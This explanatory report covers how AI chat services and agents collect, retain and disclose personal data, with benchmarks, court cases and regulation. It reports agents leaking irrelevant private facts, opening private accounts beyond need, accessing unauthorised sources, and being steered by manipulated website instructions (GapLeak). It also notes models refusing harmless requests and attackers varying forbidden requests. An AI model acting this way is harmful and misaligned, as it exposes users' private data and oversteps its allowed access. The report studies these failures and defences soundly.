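Correcting the bias can take more data than finding it, especially if the model performs badly for some people because its training data included too few like them. The duty to delete the sensitive data may also force a bank to collect it again, since a credit model that is fair this year may not be fair after retraining. Keeping the sample for later checks would be cheaper and would spare customers a second request, but a thief could steal it in the meantime.

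In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The proposal was part of a package of AI Act amendments, which lawmakers finished much sooner than the separate GDPR amendments. They restored "strictly necessary" during negotiations, and the package took effect in July 2026.

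## What AI services and agents may see and keep

People keep giving AI services personal data after a model's training ends. They ask chatbots about rashes, debts and divorces, and paste in emails from colleagues who never agreed to it. The service needs some of this data to answer, but normally only until it has sent the reply. Providers keep the data longer for other purposes. An assistant that can search a mailbox or book a trip can also reach far more data than its user types.

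### From a prompt to a tool call

For every reply, a chatbot service sends the model a block of text called the context, which contains the provider's instructions, the new prompt and usually the earlier messages in the chat. A phone number typed in the first message may therefore reach the model again when the user sends the tenth.

Many services add long-term memory, a set of notes about the user drawn from earlier chats. Users can also let the service search their email, calendar or cloud storage. An agent is an assistant that acts as well as answers. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as a weather service or a shop, and the programs' replies also go into the context. The provider then saves the exchange in the user's history and may put copies in logs used to find faults and abuse.

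Deleting one copy doesn't always delete the others. Deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't delete a file saved separately from it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting an app stops future access to its data, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that already used that data until the user deletes them.

The provider of a consumer chatbot is normally the controller. If a company buys the service for its staff, the company is usually the controller and the provider is its processor, though the provider may still be a controller for data it uses for its own purposes.

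### How long the services keep chats

The table compares the consumer versions of three services. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats seen by human reviewers stay for up to three years |
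| Training | Users can switch it off | Only if the user allows it, with copies kept for up to five years | Users can switch it off |
| Other long periods | Security and legal obligations | Two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, seven for their safety scores | Not specified |

Keeping a chat until the user deletes it is easy to justify if the user wants a history, but training a model on it is a separate purpose.

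Anthropic extended its data retention in 2025, when it asked consumer users whether it could train on their chats. Users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The pop-up that asked them had the training switch already turned on. Under the GDPR a pre-set switch can't count as consent, so a company that uses one needs another legal basis, in practice legitimate interest. Users who change their mind can delete a chat to keep it out of future training, but this doesn't remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

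Google's default retention period is shorter than "until deleted", and users can shorten it further. The exception for human review is harder to reconcile with data minimisation. Google (2025) said that it keeps reviewed chats separately from the user's account, so deleting the account's activity doesn't remove them. A chat about someone's village, job and illness may identify them without an account name. The 2026 notice still has the three-year retention period, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Human review is also possible when users turn off the setting that saves activity, because Google (2026) still uses reviewers to help protect its services and the public.

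AI services also keep copies of chats in private modes for a while. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google said in a 2025 notice that it keeps chats for 72 hours when activity saving is turned off.

Under its general privacy policy, Meta has no fixed retention period and decides case by case how long it needs information. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, so someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Users could not opt out, but Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. At first it left out the EU and the UK, where the plan would have come up against the *Schrems* ruling, which bars using all types of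 data for advertising without distinction. The exclusions still leave a problem when subjects overlap, since a question about gentle walks after a knee operation concerns both hiking and health.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Anyone with a strong enough legal claim may be able to demand stored conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise delete.

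The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. It didn't cover OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained on their chats. Its promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal obligations, but for more than four months that exception applied to most of its users. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

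A second dispute concerned which chats the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million and settled for a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding no case law that required her to choose the least intrusive way of providing the evidence.

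European courts must consider less intrusive ways to obtain evidence. In a 2023 dispute between Swedish building companies (C-268/21), one side wanted the other's register of workers' hours, which the law required for tax checks. The Court of Justice held that a judge deciding whether to order disclosure of such a document must take account of data minimisation, for example by considering whether to replace the names with codes. OpenAI's offer to search the sample would have carried more weight under that approach. But the publishers could reasonably have replied that they needed the irrelevant chats too, to show how often ChatGPT copied articles, and that they had no reason to let their opponent select the evidence.

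Even without names, some chats could still identify their authors. The businesses with no stored chats were in a much safer position.

### How much of a prompt the model needs

Users volunteer most of what they tell a chatbot, so its provider isn't at fault for receiving personal details in the way that a company is for demanding ones it doesn't need. But the provider can still design the service to need less. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal detail could be removed from prompts before the answers got worse.

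The researchers used 533 prompts, of which 315 came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest were multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. Software marked each personal detail, which the researchers could leave alone, make vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York) or replace with a label such as "[GEOLOCATION]". They began with the most heavily edited version of each prompt and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. For the conversations, another model compared the answer with the one the original prompt had produced. For the multiple-choice questions, the answer had to be correct.

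In the conversations, GPT-5 did not need 85.7% of the details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. More capable models generally needed less, which helps because people tend to take sensitive problems to the large models that run on a company's servers.

These results show what is possible, but the method isn't a tool for achieving it, because it has to send the original prompt to the model to judge whether an edited one works as well. That is the disclosure it is meant to avoid. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details a prompt needed, the models mostly shared too much, often making a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. The multiple-choice results, where 98% of the details could be removed from prompts to GPT-4.1, are also optimistic because the researchers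 kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row.

Part of the success came from putting the user's real details back into the reply before judging it, so a letter the model addressed to "[NAME1]" reached the user with the right name. A phone or browser could put the name back without the provider seeing it.

### What agents pass on

An agent can disclose data that its user never meant to share. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented chat, email or note that contained useful information and irrelevant private facts. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. It approved the code and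 mentioned the absence in its public comment.

GPT-4o leaked irrelevant private information in 36% of the tasks, GPT-4o mini in 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. Instructions that explained which information was sensitive, with worked examples, cut these rates to about 9%, 18% and 7%. They also made the agents slightly less successful at their tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 45.5% to 41.5%, mostly because it refused harmless requests. These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the rates. Free text gives an agent room to repeat what it has read, and at least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

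Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking a model whether it should share something makes it look more careful than it is. This was true of GPT-4o, which answered wrongly about 9% of the time when asked but leaked information in 36% of tasks. The evidence for the other models is weaker than they suggest, because the figures they give for those models' privacy while carrying out tasks match the models' task-success rates elsewhere in the paper. Judged by the measured leak rates, both Llama models did better when carrying out tasks than when asked.

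Models can also disclose too much when they call tools. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. When asked to request a day off because of anxiety, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks in the email to the manager. With explicit privacy instructions, the share of tool calls with unnecessary sensitive data was still 36% for GPT-4o and 76% for Llama.

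### What agents open

An agent can also break the rule by opening a record it didn't need, even if it passes nothing on. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) uses 55 invented tasks in which the agent lacks one fact. The agent can find it by asking the user, looking at a public page or opening a private account. All three give the same answer, but the private account also contains unrelated personal data.

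Five models with downloadable weights opened the private account in 30% of runs on average, from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4. An agent choosing at random among the three sources would open it in a third of runs, so most of the models showed little or no preference for the less intrusive sources. When the user couldn't reply, the average rose to 45%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the other two sources. Telling the agents that the task was urgent made no difference.

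Under the *Mousse* test, every visit to a private account was unnecessary, because a less intrusive source would always have served just as well.

A general instruction to protect privacy cut the average only from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was cut the average to 22.7% on its own, and using both halved it to about 15%. Developers can add the labels fairly easily, since each is a line of text in a tool's description. But even with both measures, the agents opened about one private account in every seven runs, and the tests didn't include the leading commercial models.

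### Booking a car from the airport

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a car from the airport to her hotel on Friday, and gives it her flight number. The agent can read her mailbox, calendar and travel account. The table compares what the booking needs with what the agent could see.

| Needed for the booking | Least intrusive source | What a broader search exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal and landing time | A public flight-tracking page | Passport details, payment details and her full itinerary in the travel account |
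| Hotel address | Her answer to a question, or one confirmation email | The rest of her mailbox |
| A way for the driver to find her | Her first name and the ride app's messaging function | Her phone number, contacts and photo |
| Payment | The card that the ride app already has | The card number in the chat and its logs |

If an agent is looking for the address of a user's hotel in her mailbox of 40,000 messages, it needs only one line from one of them. A search for hotel confirmations with Friday's date might return three messages. Software on her side could extract the address and pass only that to the agent, so the text of the emails never enters its context.

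What data an agent needs depends on the circumstances. If a user hadn't given the flight number and was already on the plane, the agent would have to find it somewhere, so it would need to read her airline confirmation. It still wouldn't need to open her whole travel account if the confirmation contained the number.

Her calendar might also show an appointment with an oncologist that Friday. The ride company doesn't need to know about the appointment to take her to the hotel, but if she wants to go straight to the clinic, the company needs the clinic's address. The only way to hide the destination is to get out a street away, and that choice should be hers. After the trip, the assistant has no reason to store the journey in its long-term memory unless she asks it to.

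### Filtering before the data leaves

Instructions still leave many failures, so researchers have built filters that don't depend on the agent's own judgment. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the user's device. Agents that operate a computer often receive a description of everything on the screen, including notifications and other open windows. The filter scores each element from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. It removes unnecessary elements, replaces the contents of necessary but sensitive ones with a placeholder, and sends the rest.

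In tests on 662 combinations of page and task, Minim kept 12% of the elements. It disclosed about 10% of the sensitive, irrelevant information that the full screen would have disclosed, and kept 99.3% of the buttons and fields needed for the task. When general-purpose models did the scoring instead, they leaked about two to three times as much. The tests measured whether the necessary elements survived, not whether an agent could then finish the task. Some tasks may also need the real value behind a placeholder, such as a delivery address, which the device itself would have to fill in.

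ToolMinimize works at a later point, between the agent and the tool. It compares each tool call with the tool's stated requirements, then removes unneeded details or makes them less specific. When an agent asks a weather service about "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Avenue", the filter sends "New York, NY" instead. On 307 tool calls from three models, it reduced a weighted score of unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%.

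That figure covers only the data the filter detected. Its standard version found just 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a name-recognition program raised this to about 74%. Li and Xu also ran 20 tasks to completion against simulated services, and four failed because the filter had removed an address that a map service needed. An optional check catches irrelevant details within emails, but it sends the text to GPT-4o, which exposes the data to another recipient.

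Both filters control what the agent receives or sends, but not which accounts it can reach. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when a task lacked some information, agents went to sources they had no authority to use, and manipulated instructions on a website led them to disclose what they had collected. Telling agents to use only the minimum information partly reduced the leaks but made the agents worse at their tasks. A safer design gives the agent access to only one email or one day's calendar and ends that access after the booking.

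### Why providers want logs

Safety monitoring is the strongest argument for keeping more data. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, and each may look harmless alone. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to store nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), staff can't read the conversations by default, approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

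Many business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found the models hard to use with confidential data, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In August OpenAI announced a different arrangement, in which conversations stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). In September Anthropic followed with a similar system that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

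"Zero retention" is a slightly misleading name for these systems, because somebody still stores the conversations. They reduce the number of organisations holding the data, which matters if the provider suffers a breach or receives a court order. They do less for a bank's client whose file appears in a prompt, since the bank now keeps another copy of it. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

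The new systems also weaken the legal case for the old approach, because both companies now say they can detect misuse without holding readable logs. Monitoring may still be harder when an attacker spreads requests over many customers. But consumers are not offered these systems, and a regulator could reasonably ask why their chats should have weaker protection than a bank's. Anthropic would also have to explain why it needs to keep a safety score for five years longer than the flagged chat that produced it.

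### Recording events without the conversation

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties. An assistant that books cars would not normally count as high-risk.

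The Act requires most systems to keep a record of events, but not a transcript of everything they read. Face recognition systems that identify people at a distance must also log the image or other input that led to a match.

Regulators have so far said more about what agents may access than about what they must record. In January 2026 the ICO published an exploratory report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance. The ICO warned that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal data than their instructions need. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, including when an agent opens the wrong file. A purpose such as "book travel that an employee has requested" rules out most mailboxes and databases, while "help staff with their work" is as loose as "improving our services".

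A firm needs a log to show that its agent obeys such a limit. For the airport booking, the log could record the time, each source the agent opened, each tool it called and whether the user approved the booking. It wouldn't need the passport number or the text of an email. If the agent had opened the travel account, the log would show the unnecessary access without copying what the agent saw there. The log is personal data too, because it shows when someone travelled. France's CNIL recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep personal-data access logs for six months to a year.
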